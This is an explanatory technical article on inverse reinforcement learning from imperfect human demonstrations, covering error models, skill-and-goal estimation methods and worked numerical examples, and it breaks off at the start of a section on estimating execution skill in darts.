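# Inferring a demonstrator's goal when their control is imprecise or their beliefs about the environment are wrong

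## How a goal becomes a flawed demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring what someone wants from what they do. Typically, a person demonstrates a task to a machine, which infers a reward function that represents the person's goal by assigning a number to each situation or action. People choose carelessly, their hands slip, and they misjudge how equipment will respond, but most methods assume that the demonstration is good or nearly so. A learner that doesn't account for these mistakes will copy them or, worse, infer that the person wanted them.

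Toddlers can recognize the goal behind some failed attempts. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested four groups of ten 18-month-olds with five toys built in the laboratory, so that no child could have played with them before. One group watched an adult complete a particular act with each toy, such as pulling a dumbbell apart or pressing a recessed button with a stick. Another group watched the adult try each act three times without ever succeeding. For example, the adult's hand slid off the end of the dumbbell, or the stick came down to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high. Of the two control groups, one saw no demonstration and the other saw the adult handle the toys without attempting the acts.

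Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy. Children who had watched only failures produced an average of 4.0 of the five target acts, against 3.8 for those who had watched successes, a difference easily explained by chance. The control groups averaged 1.2 with no demonstration and 1.0 after watching the adult handle the toys. The children were able to copy what they saw, since nine of the ten in the handling group reproduced at least one of the adult's arbitrary movements, but those who had watched failed attempts usually performed the target act instead of copying the failure.

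A second experiment used only the dumbbell. Half of the 60 children watched a person's hand slip off it, and half watched a mechanical device make the same pulls and slips. The dumbbell was then pulled apart by 60% of the children who saw the person and 10% of those who saw the machine. So the movements alone did not suggest the goal, and the children seem to have needed an agent they could attribute it to. Meltzoff cautions that the children may have seen the act as having a goal without imagining any intention in the adult's mind.

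The children saw an adult who knew how the toys worked and chose the right action, but pretended to miss. The misses fell on different sides of the target, so the target lay among them. Someone with a wrong idea of how a toy worked would have missed the same way each time, and the misses would have suggested a different target. Children probably learn to handle that harder case later. Meltzoff describes a growing consensus that children begin to understand beliefs as interpretations of the world, rather than copies of it, at about 3 to 5 years.

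### Copying the action or inferring the goal

Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process. A state s is a situation, such as the position of a cart on a track, and an action a is something the person can do in that situation. The real dynamics T(s′|s,a) give the probability that action a in state s leads to the new state s′. The reward function R(s,a,s′) gives how much the person values that step. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that a person or machine takes action a in state s.

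Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the machine-learning version of IRL to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and show that economists had independently reached nearly the same equations while inferring people's preferences from sequences of choices.

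Copying a demonstrator's policy is simpler than inferring their reward, but an inferred reward can guide a machine in situations the demonstrations don't cover. The standard copying method, behaviour cloning, fits a function from states to the demonstrator's actions, which it treats as correct. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, compare the two approaches on a robot that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy might learn to turn right at a certain intersection but have no guidance at intersections the expert never visited. A robot that has inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through streets it has no demonstration for.

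Rawat and Rust describe a four-legged walker, trained by an imitation method, that failed completely when experimenters disabled two of its legs, while one with a separately recovered reward developed a new crawling gait. They also describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, a model of route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model has 360 million parameters and improved route quality by 16–24%.

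None of this deals with bad demonstrations. Gammelli and colleagues list dependence on the expert's quality among the limits of behaviour cloning, and a child who cloned the adult in Meltzoff's experiment would have poked the box beside the button. Inferring a reward avoids this problem only if the learner can explain how a person who wanted the button pressed could end up poking the box. The learner needs an error model, which is an assumption about how a reward function turns into observed, imperfect behaviour.

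### From goal to outcome

Suppose a tennis player wants to land the ball in the far corner. That goal is the reward. To act on it, the player needs some idea of where each possible stroke would send the ball, which is the internal dynamics model. The player then picks a stroke (the choice), the arm makes roughly that stroke (the execution), and physics determines where the ball lands (the real outcome).

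The person plans with an internal model, $\hat{T}$, which may differ from how the world actually works, T. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, give hitting a ball into the net and skidding on an icy road as everyday examples. They also cite a classic study in which people's judgments about projectiles tended to ignore or underestimate inertia. Actions based on a wrong model can look foolish from outside, even though they would be close to the best available if the world worked as the person thinks.

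The choice may be inconsistent, because someone who knows which option is better will still sometimes take the other through haste or inattention. The usual measure is choice precision, β, which is higher the more reliably a person picks the action they value most.

The movement may also be imprecise, so that the executed action differs from the intended one. *Spatial uncertainty and environmental geometry in navigation* models a traveller's actual turn as a random draw from a von Mises distribution (roughly, a bell curve for angles) centred on the intended turn. For a push along a line, the simplest model adds a random error of typical size σ, the execution noise, to the intended push.

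The errors leave different traces, at least in the simple cases:

| Error | Link where it enters | In symbols | What repeated attempts look like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong beliefs | Internal dynamics model | $\hat{T}$ differs from T | The same miss in the same direction, until the person learns better |
| Inconsistent choice | Choice | Low β | Worse options turn up now and then, the costliest least often |
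| Imprecise movement | Execution | σ above zero | Actions scatter around the aim, whatever a miss costs |

Real demonstrations mix all of them, so a learner rarely gets to read one row of the table at a time.

### The softmax choice rule

Most work on the subject describes inconsistent choice with one formula, the softmax rule:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a'))}$$

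Here Q(s,a) is the value the person places on taking action a in state s, including everything they expect to follow from it, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the actions a′ available to them. The person picks at random when β = 0, and as β grows without limit, the probability that they pick the action they value most approaches certainty.

Suppose a person chooses between two options, valued 2 and 1, and β is 1. The exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, so the person picks the better option about 73% of the time. At β = 3, that rises to about 95%. For a given β, these percentages depend only on the gap between the values, so options valued 102 and 101 would give the same results.

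For a task with many steps, Q has to include the future. The soft Bellman equations supply it:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\hat{T}(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

$$V(s)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a}\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a))$$

The first equation defines Q, the value of an action, as the reward it brings now plus the discounted value V of the state it leads to, averaged over the next states s′ that the person thinks possible. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The second equation gives V for a state by combining the Q values of all the actions available there. Because Q and V depend on each other, a computer starts with a guess for V, calculates Q, recalculates V, and repeats until the values almost stop changing.

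*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the word "soft". In the ordinary Bellman equation, V is the value of the best action. The soft version replaces that maximum with a smoother function, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which approaches the maximum as β grows.

The soft value of the two options above is about 2.31, although neither option is worth more than 2. Economists explain this by assuming that the person never errs, as Rawat and Rust describe. Each option also has some private appeal that changes from one occasion to the next, and the person, who can see it, always takes the option with the higher total. Having both options is therefore worth more than having only the better one, because the other sometimes has the higher total. Machine-learning work reaches the same formula by assuming that the person directly prefers varied behaviour.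 Some of it treats the 27% as error, in which case the future is worth what it would be to someone who never makes mistakes.

The formula is consistent with both readings, but the right one determines what a helpful machine should do. If the 27% is error, the machine should override it. If it reflects reasons the observer can't see, the machine should leave it alone. Calling β a measure of skill assumes the 27% is error.

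In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) model each human error by altering one part of the Bellman equation. For noisy choice, they replace the maximum with an average weighted by choice probability. This average values the two options together at 1.73, so the papers use the same choice rule but compute the value of the future differently. For wrong beliefs, they alter the transition probabilities. To model the illusion of control, for instance, they raise each probability to a power n and rescale so that the total is 1. With n = 2, an action that works 80% of the time seems to the person to work about 94% of the time.

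Optimism is harder to handle because the person's beliefs depend on the reward. Chan and colleagues model it by inflating the probability of outcomes according to how much the person values them, so a learner can't study the belief and the reward separately. Their list also includes errors that aren't in choice, belief or movement, such as short-sightedness and an exaggerated fear of losses, so a learner that allows for only the three errors in the table will miss some.

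The sources use different notation. Rawat and Rust write β for the discount factor and σ for the inverse of choice precision, while Reddy and colleagues fix the precision at 1 and leave it out of their equations.

### A joystick that moves the cart too far

A learner can use these equations to infer the person's goal from their actions. It proposes a reward function, solves for Q, and computes how probable the observed actions would be under the softmax rule. Then it tries other reward functions and keeps the ones that make the actions most probable. But solving for Q requires $\hat{T}$, the person's beliefs about the dynamics, which the learner can't observe. Reddy and colleagues note that earlier IRL work uses the real dynamics instead. Economists do much the same under the name "rational expectations", which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption.

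A person drives a cart along a track with a joystick, starting from position 0. A push of size a moves the cart 2a, but the person believes that it moves the cart a. They want the cart at position 3, so they push 3, and the cart lands at 6. They made the push they intended, and it was the right choice given their belief. A learner that assumes the person's beliefs are correct will conclude that they wanted 6.

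It will also be very sure of it. Suppose the learner weighs just two goals, 3 and 6, and starts out undecided between them. Let the possible pushes be the whole numbers from 0 to 6, let the reward be minus the squared distance between the cart's final position and the goal, and set β to 1. If the learner assumes that the person understands the joystick, a push of 3 has a probability of about 0.96 under goal 6 and 0.00017 under goal 3. Those are odds of nearly 6,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong goal. Put the person's actual belief into the same calculation and the probabilities become about 0.00009 under goal 6 and 0.56 under goal 3, which is more than 6,000 to 1 in favour of the right one. (Whether a learner could find the 3 without already knowing the belief is another and harder question.)

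More data of the same kind makes the inference worse. A second identical push raises the odds for the wrong goal to about 33 million to 1. If the person understood the joystick but had imprecise control, they would aim for a push of 1.5 and the landings would scatter around 3, so a learner could recover the right goal by averaging enough of them. Averaging doesn't correct for this person's mistaken belief about the joystick, which makes the landings cluster around 6.

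Inferred rewards are useful because they still apply when the environment changes, but this also means that a wrongly inferred reward can keep causing errors. Suppose an engineer later fixes the joystick so that the cart moves by exactly the amount of the push. A machine that had merely copied the push of 3 would now stop at 3, by luck. The machine that had inferred a reward would push 6 and stop at 6, in pursuit of a goal nobody had.

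A person who sees the cart go past 3 may ease off the next time, but people can adjust too little even while they sense their own motion. *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration* (Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2022) reports this in participants who used a joystick to steer through a virtual landscape to a target that had appeared briefly and then vanished. Between trials, the experimenters varied the joystick from controlling speed to controlling acceleration, which made it more sluggish. For a target at a given distance, participants travelled further when the control was more sluggish. The correlation between sluggishness and error in distance averaged 0.36 when they could see their motion and 0.52 when they could only feel it. A biased estimate of the joystick's dynamics explained the pattern well.

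Those participants had a hard task because the controls kept changing and they got no feedback on how close they had come. Someone with one joystick, a visible cart and an afternoon to practise should do better. Reddy and colleagues have in mind a situation between these two, in which an operator has had some practice with a remote-controlled robot but still finds it unintuitive. The operator's belief is still wrong but has stopped changing.

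## Inconsistent choices: estimating skill together with the goal

When someone takes a bad turn, a learner can attribute it to carelessness or to a preference. The softmax rule allows for carelessness through the choice precision β, but most methods fix β in advance, usually at a value that suits an expert. A learner that allows for less error has to explain more of the person's behaviour by what they want.

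Suppose someone steers a robot past ten forks. At nine of them they keep to a marked road, although cutting across would be a little quicker. At the tenth they cut through a restricted area and save a lot of time. The learner considers two possible goals, following the rules and saving time. If the goal is to follow the rules, the marked road is better by 1 unit at each of the nine forks, and the shortcut at the tenth is a mistake, worse by 3 units. If the goal is to save time, each of the nine choices to stay on the road is a mistake, worse by 0.3 units, and the shortcut is better by 3 units.

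With β fixed at 10, the ten choices favour the hurried goal by about 13 to 1, because it implies nine small mistakes with a total loss of 2.7, while the rule-follower's goal implies one big mistake with a loss of 3. With β at 1, the same choices favour the rule-follower by about 6.5 to 1, because an occasional big mistake is now plausible but nine small mistakes in nine choices are still unlikely.

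The choices are also evidence about β. If the learner starts by assigning equal probability to the four combinations of goal and precision, it ends up assigning 87% probability to a rule-follower with β = 1. The two combinations with β = 10 together have a probability below one in a billion, because some of the choices are mistakes under either goal, and someone that careful would almost never make them.

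### One person, two unknowns

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, apply this reasoning to whole tasks. By expertise they mean a person's ability to choose the actions that best serve their own objective, so a skilled driver with odd preferences still counts as an expert. (They use β for the inverse of choice precision. The figures below are converted.)

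They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, R = θ·φ. The features φ describe a step, for example its length or whether it enters a restricted area, and the weights θ are the person's preferences. Given a guess at θ and β, the learner solves the soft Bellman equations and gets a probability for every action. The likelihood of a set of demonstrations Ξ is the product of those probabilities over every state and action in it:

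$$P(\Xi\mid\theta,\beta)=\prod_{(s,a)\in\Xi}\exp\big(\beta\,[Q_{\theta,\beta}(s,a)-V_{\theta,\beta}(s)]\big)$$

Bayes' rule then turns this into a belief about both unknowns at once:

$$P(\theta,\beta\mid\Xi)\propto P(\Xi\mid\theta,\beta)\,P(\theta,\beta)$$

The last factor is the learner's prior. Doubling every reward and halving β would leave the choice probabilities unchanged, so the learner has to fix the scale of the rewards. The simpler version of the method does this by making the weights add up to 1.

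That version uses a finite list of pairs, each combining preferences with a skill level. The learner solves the Bellman equations once for each pair. After each demonstration, it multiplies its belief in each pair by the likelihood of that demonstration under that pair, then rescales the beliefs so that they add up to 1. The finite list makes this quick, but the true pair may not be on it.

The optimisation version searches a fine grid of values instead. It starts from a random pair, picks a neighbouring pair, and compares how well the two explain the data. The search moves to the neighbour if it does better, and otherwise moves there with a probability equal to the ratio of the two scores. After up to 1,000 steps, the estimate is the average of the pairs visited.

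The researchers tested both versions on simulated drivers who steered a robot across random maps with one-way roads, slow zones, crowded areas and areas to avoid. The drivers' precision ranged from 0.1, which is close to random, to 100. The researchers measured regret, which is how far the values of states under the inferred preferences differ from their values under the true ones. In 300 runs of 20 drives each, regret was about 100 times larger for a learner with a wrong fixed skill level than for one that estimated both skill and preferences.

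That figure reflects a large error, because the researchers deliberately used a skill value from a different skill group. A learner that is only slightly wrong about skill should lose much less. Learners that assumed the wrong preferences also misjudged the driver's skill, most clearly when the driver was good or middling.

About five drives were enough to place a driver in the right skill group. Regret came close to zero after about ten drives, but learning the weights took about fifteen, because different weights can lead to the same route. The two least skilled groups were hard to tell apart, since drivers in both act almost at random, though more drives helped.

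When the true pair was missing from the list, regret was about six times larger and the error in estimated skill tripled. In these cases, the list-based version had about 2.5 times the regret of the optimisation version, but ran four times as fast.

Results from real people were less clear. In an earlier study, eight users had drawn preferred roads and no-go areas on the floor plan of a simulated warehouse and then steered a robot through it. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues analysed six of the recordings, using one drive per user and 95 combinations of preferences and skill. The estimated β was about 3.3 to 3.6 for three users and about 1.0 to 1.1 for the other three. The group with the lower estimated skill included the two longest drives, which also had the most wrong-way moves. One of these drives took 176 steps, 40 of them the wrong way along a road, while the best route for that user's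 inferred preferences takes 110 steps and has no wrong-way moves.

Nobody knows what these users preferred, so this shows only that the estimates are plausible. Some of them are hard to believe. The learner estimated that two users put no weight on avoiding restricted areas, although both had drawn those areas themselves and one never entered any. Another user drove one of the shortest routes but still got a low skill estimate. One drive wasn't enough to tell whether this user was a skilled driver with no interest in the roads or an unskilled one with no interest in the restricted areas.

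### Comparing several demonstrators

If several people share a goal, the learner can estimate their skill by comparing them, even without labels for who is good. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih et al., 2022) does this with a method called ILEED. ILEED learns a policy instead of a reward, but it models skill in more detail by letting each person's expertise vary from state to state. For example, someone can be good at washing dishes and bad at vacuuming.

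The method gives each state a list of numbers, f(s), for the skills that the state calls for, and gives each person i a matching list, ω_i, for how good they are at each skill. Multiplying the lists entry by entry, adding up, and squeezing the total into the range from 0 to 1 gives the person's expertise in that state, ρ_i(s). For a task with a finite set of actions A, the person's behaviour is then a blend of the best policy π* and random choice:

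$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

When actions are continuous, as with a robot arm, low expertise instead widens the spread of actions around the expert's. The blend is cruder than the softmax rule in that it makes a disastrous slip as likely as a harmless one.

ILEED starts with a guess at π*, f and ω, then adjusts all three to make everyone's actions more probable. It raises the estimated expertise of people whose actions often match the current policy, then moves the policy closer to what those people do. The process can settle on a poor answer, so in simulated tasks the researchers ran it 20 times and kept the run with the highest likelihood.

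At a hypothetical junction with four possible actions, Ann turns left 90% of the time, Bob turns left 40% of the time, and both spread the rest evenly over the other three actions. A learner that cloned the pooled data would turn left 65% of the time. ILEED can instead fit the data with a best policy that always turns left and expertise of 0.87 for Ann and 0.2 for Bob. But a best policy that turns left only 90% of the time fits equally well, which makes Ann a perfect expert and gives Bob an expertise of 0.23.

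Data from one junction can't settle this. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the method finds the true best policy only under extra conditions. The learner must already have the right skill list for every state, and the lists must overlap enough that a person's expertise in one state limits what it can be in others. More demonstrators make a false solution less likely.

ILEED did best when most of the data was low quality. In a small simulated world with obstacles, one demonstrator followed a trained policy 99% of the time, while the other nine followed it 1% of the time and otherwise acted at random. Behaviour cloning earned a reward of 0.18 and ILEED 0.91. In another test, three demonstrators were each an expert in one of three linked tasks and nearly random in the other two. The best demonstrator scored 0.44, and ILEED scored 0.70 by combining their strengths.

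The gains were smaller with human data. Six people of varying ability guided a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Averaged over seven subsets of their demonstrations, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for a version of cloning with memory. The advantage was 7 to 8 percentage points on subsets from two people of similar ability, 3 to 4 points on subsets that mixed two ability levels, and zero on the full set from all six, where both methods reached 78.0%. If the benefit came from distinguishing good demonstrators from bad, it should have been largest where abilities differed most, so ILEED probably gains something here from modelling noise in general.

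Chess gives better evidence that the method can rank people by skill. The researchers took endgames with only kings and pawns from about 10 million online games and grouped the players into five bands by rating. The learner was given neither the ratings nor the rules. Its estimates of expertise, from the weakest band to the strongest, were 0.921, 0.927, 0.930, 0.933 and 0.933. The order is right, although the estimates for the top two bands barely differ.

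### Adding a personal bias

In ILEED, an unskilled person is a noisy copy of an expert. Yet some people are consistent and still wrong, like a driver who reliably takes corners too wide. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, describe people with two quantities. Besides a precision β_i, each person has a bias b_i, which shifts the reward they act on away from the true one:

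$$R_i=(\theta+b_i)\cdot\phi$$

The person then chooses by the softmax rule with this shifted reward. The method, IRLEED, estimates the shared weights θ along with each person's bias and precision. Unlike ILEED, it recovers a reward.

Each round begins with the learner solving for every person's policy under the current estimates. It then compares the features in that person's demonstrations with the features that the policy would produce. Call the difference Δ_i. If someone spends more time on marked roads than their estimated policy would, the road entry of Δ_i is positive. The learner changes its estimates in these directions:

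$$\theta:\ \sum_i\beta_i\Delta_i\qquad\quad b_i:\ \beta_i\Delta_i\qquad\quad \beta_i:\ (\theta+b_i)\cdot\Delta_i$$

The shared weights shift to fit everyone's choices, with more influence from precise people, while each person's bias shifts to fit only their own choices. A person's precision rises if they get more reward than the model predicts, as measured by their own estimated reward, and falls if they get less.

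Unlike IRLEED, standard IRL does not model each demonstrator's bias and precision. Beliaev and Pedarsani show that when standard IRL treats a mixed group as one expert, its policy performs only as well as the average demonstrator. In a simulated grid with 121 combinations of bias and precision, IRLEED improved on standard IRL by 30.3% on average. The improvement was largest when demonstrators were precise but biased.

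In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing game, the researchers created three demonstrators whose errors were systematic rather than random. Each consistently took the action it valued most, but valued actions wrongly. ILEED reached 85% of the best demonstrator's score, IQ-Learn (the IRL method that IRLEED builds on) reached 99%, and IRLEED reached 114%. When the demonstrators were also noisy, the figures were 84%, 81% and 134%, respectively.

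On the Atari game Space Invaders, the researchers combined a trained program's play with recordings of human players. IRLEED scored 910 on the mixture, against 755 for IQ-Learn and 802 for ILEED. The human players were good, and their recordings caused trouble because they came from browser screenshots with different colours and timing, so the experiment hardly tested human skill. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, IRLEED also did better than IQ-Learn on mixed data, but training on the expert's data alone worked better still.

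In the update rules, person i's contribution to the change in θ is exactly the change in b_i, so the data don't determine how much of a person's behaviour comes from the shared goal and how much from their bias. The learner could set the shared goal to zero and give each person an unrelated goal. Beliaev and Pedarsani discourage this with a penalty on large biases, but say they can't guarantee recovering the true reward.

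The penalty works if people's biases point in different directions and roughly cancel out, as they did in the grid experiment, where the simulated biases were random with an average of zero. If everyone shares a bias, the learner incurs a smaller penalty by treating it as part of the goal. For example, if every driver in the group takes corners too wide, the learner will conclude that they want to take corners wide.

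### Rankings and bounds

Someone who knows the demonstrators may be able to tell the learner which attempts were better. T-REX, which Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses ranked attempts to learn a reward function under which the better-ranked attempts usually have higher total reward. A follow-up, D-REX, generates its own rankings by cloning the demonstrator and adding increasing amounts of noise to the clone, on the assumption that noisier behaviour is worse. Such methods can find a reward that leads to better performance than anyone demonstrated. However, a ranking doesn't help much when two demonstrators are equally good at different things.

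Another option is to tell the learner how far from the best each person is. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, consider a learner that watches one optimal expert and several weaker ones, and is given an upper limit on how much worse each weaker expert performs. Their example is a racing team with professional drivers, test drivers and young talents. The professional's driving shows that their line is the best, but it doesn't show how much worse other lines are. If a test driver takes a different line and is known to lose very little by it, that line must be nearly as good.

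This rules out many rewards that would fit the professional alone. A weaker expert helps most when they behave quite differently from the best expert but perform almost as well. The learner needs enough data on each expert to estimate their behavior, and Poiani and colleagues show that this can take far more demonstrations when the weaker experts act randomly.

Their method needs the optimal expert, though, and a group of amateurs may not include one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement and uses no probabilistic model of how people choose. The learner keeps only the rewards under which each person k falls short of the best possible policy by at most a declared bound ε_k.

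To write this down, let d_k(s,a) be the share of time that person k spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. The average reward they collect is then r·d_k, the sum over all states and actions of reward times share. The bound requires that, for the time shares d of every possible policy,

$$r\cdot d-r\cdot d_k\le\epsilon_k$$

Each of these conditions is linear in r, so a standard linear-programming solver can handle them. The learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy every person's bound. Adding another person can never enlarge this set, and it removes any reward under which that person would perform worse than their bound allows.

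Suppose Ann and Bob face the same choice between two options, with rewards that add up to 1. Ann picks the first option 80% of the time, and her declared bound on her average loss is 0.1. If the second option is better, she loses 0.8 times the difference on average, so it can be better by at most 0.125. If the first is better, she loses 0.2 times the difference, so it can be better by at most 0.5. Bob always picks the first option and his bound is 0.05, so the second can be better by at most 0.05. Together, these bounds mean that the first option is between 0.05 worse and 0.5 better than the second.

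The range includes a reward that assigns both options the same value and so explains nothing about the demonstrators' choices. To avoid such rewards, Kim and colleagues pick the one that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a policy known to be poor, such as acting at random. In the example, this reward is 0.5 higher for the first option than for the second.

They prove two results about when the surviving rewards are close to right. Both results measure error as the most that the truly best policy could fall short of optimal under any surviving reward, and both assume that the declared bounds don't exclude the true reward.

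One useful but unsurprising theorem covers groups in which someone, or an average of several people, behaves almost optimally. The error is then at most the distance between that average and optimal behaviour, plus the average's declared bound.

The other theorem works even if no one is close to optimal, provided the group's weaknesses vary enough that every seriously wrong reward conflicts with someone's bound. More exactly, for each such reward there must be a person who is almost as bad as their bound allows under some correct reward. Replacing the correct reward with the wrong one must also increase that person's deficit relative to the truly best policy. The person then exceeds their bound, which rules out the wrong reward. A bound that is much too loose never rules out a reward this way, so the guarantee depends on bounds that are tight as well as valid.

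Kim and colleagues also show that likelihood and ranking methods can keep a constant error on data where the error bound for their own method is arbitrarily small. In the likelihood example, one person picks the better of two options almost every time, and many others always pick the worse one. The first person has a tight bound, while the others have bounds too loose to be informative. Intersecting the bounds therefore selects the first person's choice, whereas the likelihood method adds up everyone's choices and selects the majority's.

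The likelihood method in that proof fixes each person's precision in advance, based on their bound. ILEED and IRLEED estimate it, but estimating precision under the softmax rule wouldn't help here. If the first option is better, the bad demonstrators' data are best explained by random choice, which gives each of their choices a probability of one half. If the second option is better, the best explanation is that they are experts, and each choice has a probability close to 1. With equal data from each person, two bad demonstrators are enough to outweigh the good one.

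The ranking example is less damaging. It compares the good person and two mediocre people with a bad one, but never compares the good person with the mediocre ones. The method puts all the reward on the mediocre people's favourite option, a mistake that the missing comparison might have prevented.

### Portals and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues ran an experiment on a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that move a traveller to another square. Each demonstrator knew about some of the portals and took the best route that ignored the rest. The baseline was a likelihood method with β set to 1 for every demonstrator. The score was how far the truly best policy fell short of the highest achievable return under the inferred reward, so zero is perfect.

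| Demonstrators | Method | Error with 1 person | Error with 20 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each new person knows one more portal than the last | Bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Same | Likelihood | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each person knows one portal, all different | Bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Same | Likelihood | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the group where everyone knew only one portal, nobody was close to optimal, but the bounds method still found most of the reward. The extra 19 people barely improved the likelihood method's results. A baseline that estimated each person's precision would have been a fairer comparison.

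The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic problems. A correct answer called the right tools in the right order, choosing from five tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a placeholder wherever another was needed. The researchers then tested how often the trained model scored a perfect answer above one with a single wrong tool. The likelihood method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing, while the bounds method rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with five.

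Part of that advantage may come from extra information, because the bounds method had examples of the kind of mistake the demonstrators made and the likelihood method didn't. The bounds method picks its reward by contrast with a poor policy, and here that policy wrote the placeholder for every tool.

### Where the bounds would come from

A bound is measured in units of the reward, which the learner is still trying to find. Few people could say that a colleague's driving falls short of ideal by at most 0.1, on a scale where the rewards of all states and actions add up to 1. If the bound is too small, the learner rules out the true reward, and if it's too large, the learner rules out very little.

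When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them by starting with loose values and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. This requires a measure of performance that doesn't depend on the unknown reward. In both experiments they used 0.1 for every demonstrator, including grid travellers who knew anywhere from one to all twenty portals, so the method can tolerate rough values at least in those cases.

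A task with a known goal is probably the most natural source of evidence about a person's skill. If the learner sets the goal, it can measure how far the person falls short, then assume a similar shortfall on tasks where the goal is unknown. How well this works would depend on how similar the tasks are and whether the learner can put both rewards on the same scale. Sports times and chess ratings present the same problem of scale, since each measures skill in its own units.

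### The same mistake every time

Noise models assume that a person's errors vary, but the cart driver who misjudges the joystick wants 3 and lands at 6 every time. Estimating this driver's skill along with the goal makes the inference worse. If the learner assumes the driver's beliefs are correct, a goal of 6 with very high precision makes every push almost certain, so the learner infers the wrong goal and also concludes that the driver is an expert.

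More demonstrators don't help if they all learned on similar joysticks and share the same mistaken belief about how the cart's joystick works. The travellers in the portal experiment also made systematic mistakes by walking past portals they didn't know about, but the learner could recover because at least one traveller knew about each portal. None of the mistaken cart drivers knows how the joystick works.

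A bound on how far the driver's reward falls short of the best available reward can at least keep the true goal among the candidates. Under the reward used earlier, minus the squared distance from the goal, landing at 6 when the goal is 3 gives a reward of −9. The best whole-number push would give −1, so the driver falls short by 8. With a bound of 8 or more, goal 3 remains a candidate, but so does goal 6, and the pushes give no reason to prefer 3.

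A similar ambiguity arises in recent work on demonstrators of mixed skill. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that bad behaviour is random and suppose instead that everyone mixes the same good policy and bad policy in different proportions. Their method, LEOS-IL, trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action. Because demonstrators differ in how often they follow each policy, these predictions help to sort the actions by policy, and the sorting gives an estimate of each demonstrator's proportions. The learner repeats these steps, then trains in the environment with the sorting as its reward.

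On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, LEOS-IL scored about 6,085 and ILEED scored 1,428 with six demonstrators whose share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90%. When all six had between 5% and 15% good actions, LEOS-IL scored 5,932 and ILEED scored 1,377. Real data would be harder, because the simulated demonstrators fitted the two-policy assumption exactly and Pan and colleagues gave their method the true average share of good actions.

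Even under these conditions, the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which of the two kinds of action is good. A bad policy that people follow consistently looks the same as a good one, and the method sometimes swaps the two. Pan and colleagues solve this by showing an expert five of the sorted actions and asking whether the labels are right. A single question worked about as well. In the cart example, the equivalent would be asking the driver whether they meant to stop at 6.

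## Imprecise movement: separating the intended action from the executed one

When a person's movements are imprecise, the learner sees where their hand went but not where they meant it to go. Averaging over the scatter isn't enough to recover the goal, because people who know they are imprecise pick different targets than they would if they were precise.

Suppose a throwing game has a narrow zone worth 60 points and a broad zone worth 20, and a dart that lands anywhere else scores 3. A precise thrower hits the narrow zone 90% of the time when aiming at it and always hits the broad one, so the narrow zone yields 54.3 points on average and the broad one 20. An imprecise thrower hits the narrow zone 20% of the time and the broad one 90% of the time, for averages of 14.4 and 18.3 points. The two throwers should therefore aim at different zones, although both want to score as many points as possible.

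A learner that ignores imprecision compares 60 points with 20. If choice precision β is 0.5, it calculates that someone who wants points would aim at the broad zone about twice in a billion throws. A learner that accounts for the thrower's imprecision calculates 88% of throws. The first learner will therefore infer from throws aimed there that the imprecise thrower likes the broad zone for its own sake.

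Where a darts player should aim depends on how accurately they throw. Ryan Tibshirani, Andrew Price and Jonathan Taylor calculated the best targets on a standard board in *A Statistician Plays Darts* (2011). Players accurate to within 5 mm should aim at the treble 20, the highest-scoring spot. Those accurate to 25 mm do better aiming at the treble 19, and at 60 mm the best aim is somewhat below and to the left of the centre. A poor player who aims at the treble 20 averages 10.2 points a throw, fewer than the 12.8 they would get by throwing at random.

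To use this advice, players have to know how accurate they are. They throw at the bullseye and enter their scores, and an algorithm estimates their spread. About 50 throws are enough, according to the website Maths Careers. The algorithm is given the target but not exactly where each dart landed, since a score of 12 can come from the 12, the double 6 or the treble 4, which are in different parts of the board. A learner inferring a goal from a demonstration usually has the opposite problem, because it is given where the dart landed but not where the person aimed.

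### The target as a hidden variable

Archibald and Nieves-Rivera (2024), in *Estimating Agent Skill in Continuous Action Domains*, treat the target as a hidden variable. Their method is called JEEDS, for Joint Estimation of Execution and Decision-making Skill. (They write λ for choice precision, which is β here.)

The model follows a throw from start to finish. A target t is worth the average reward of all the places where the dart might land, given the person's own execution noise σ:

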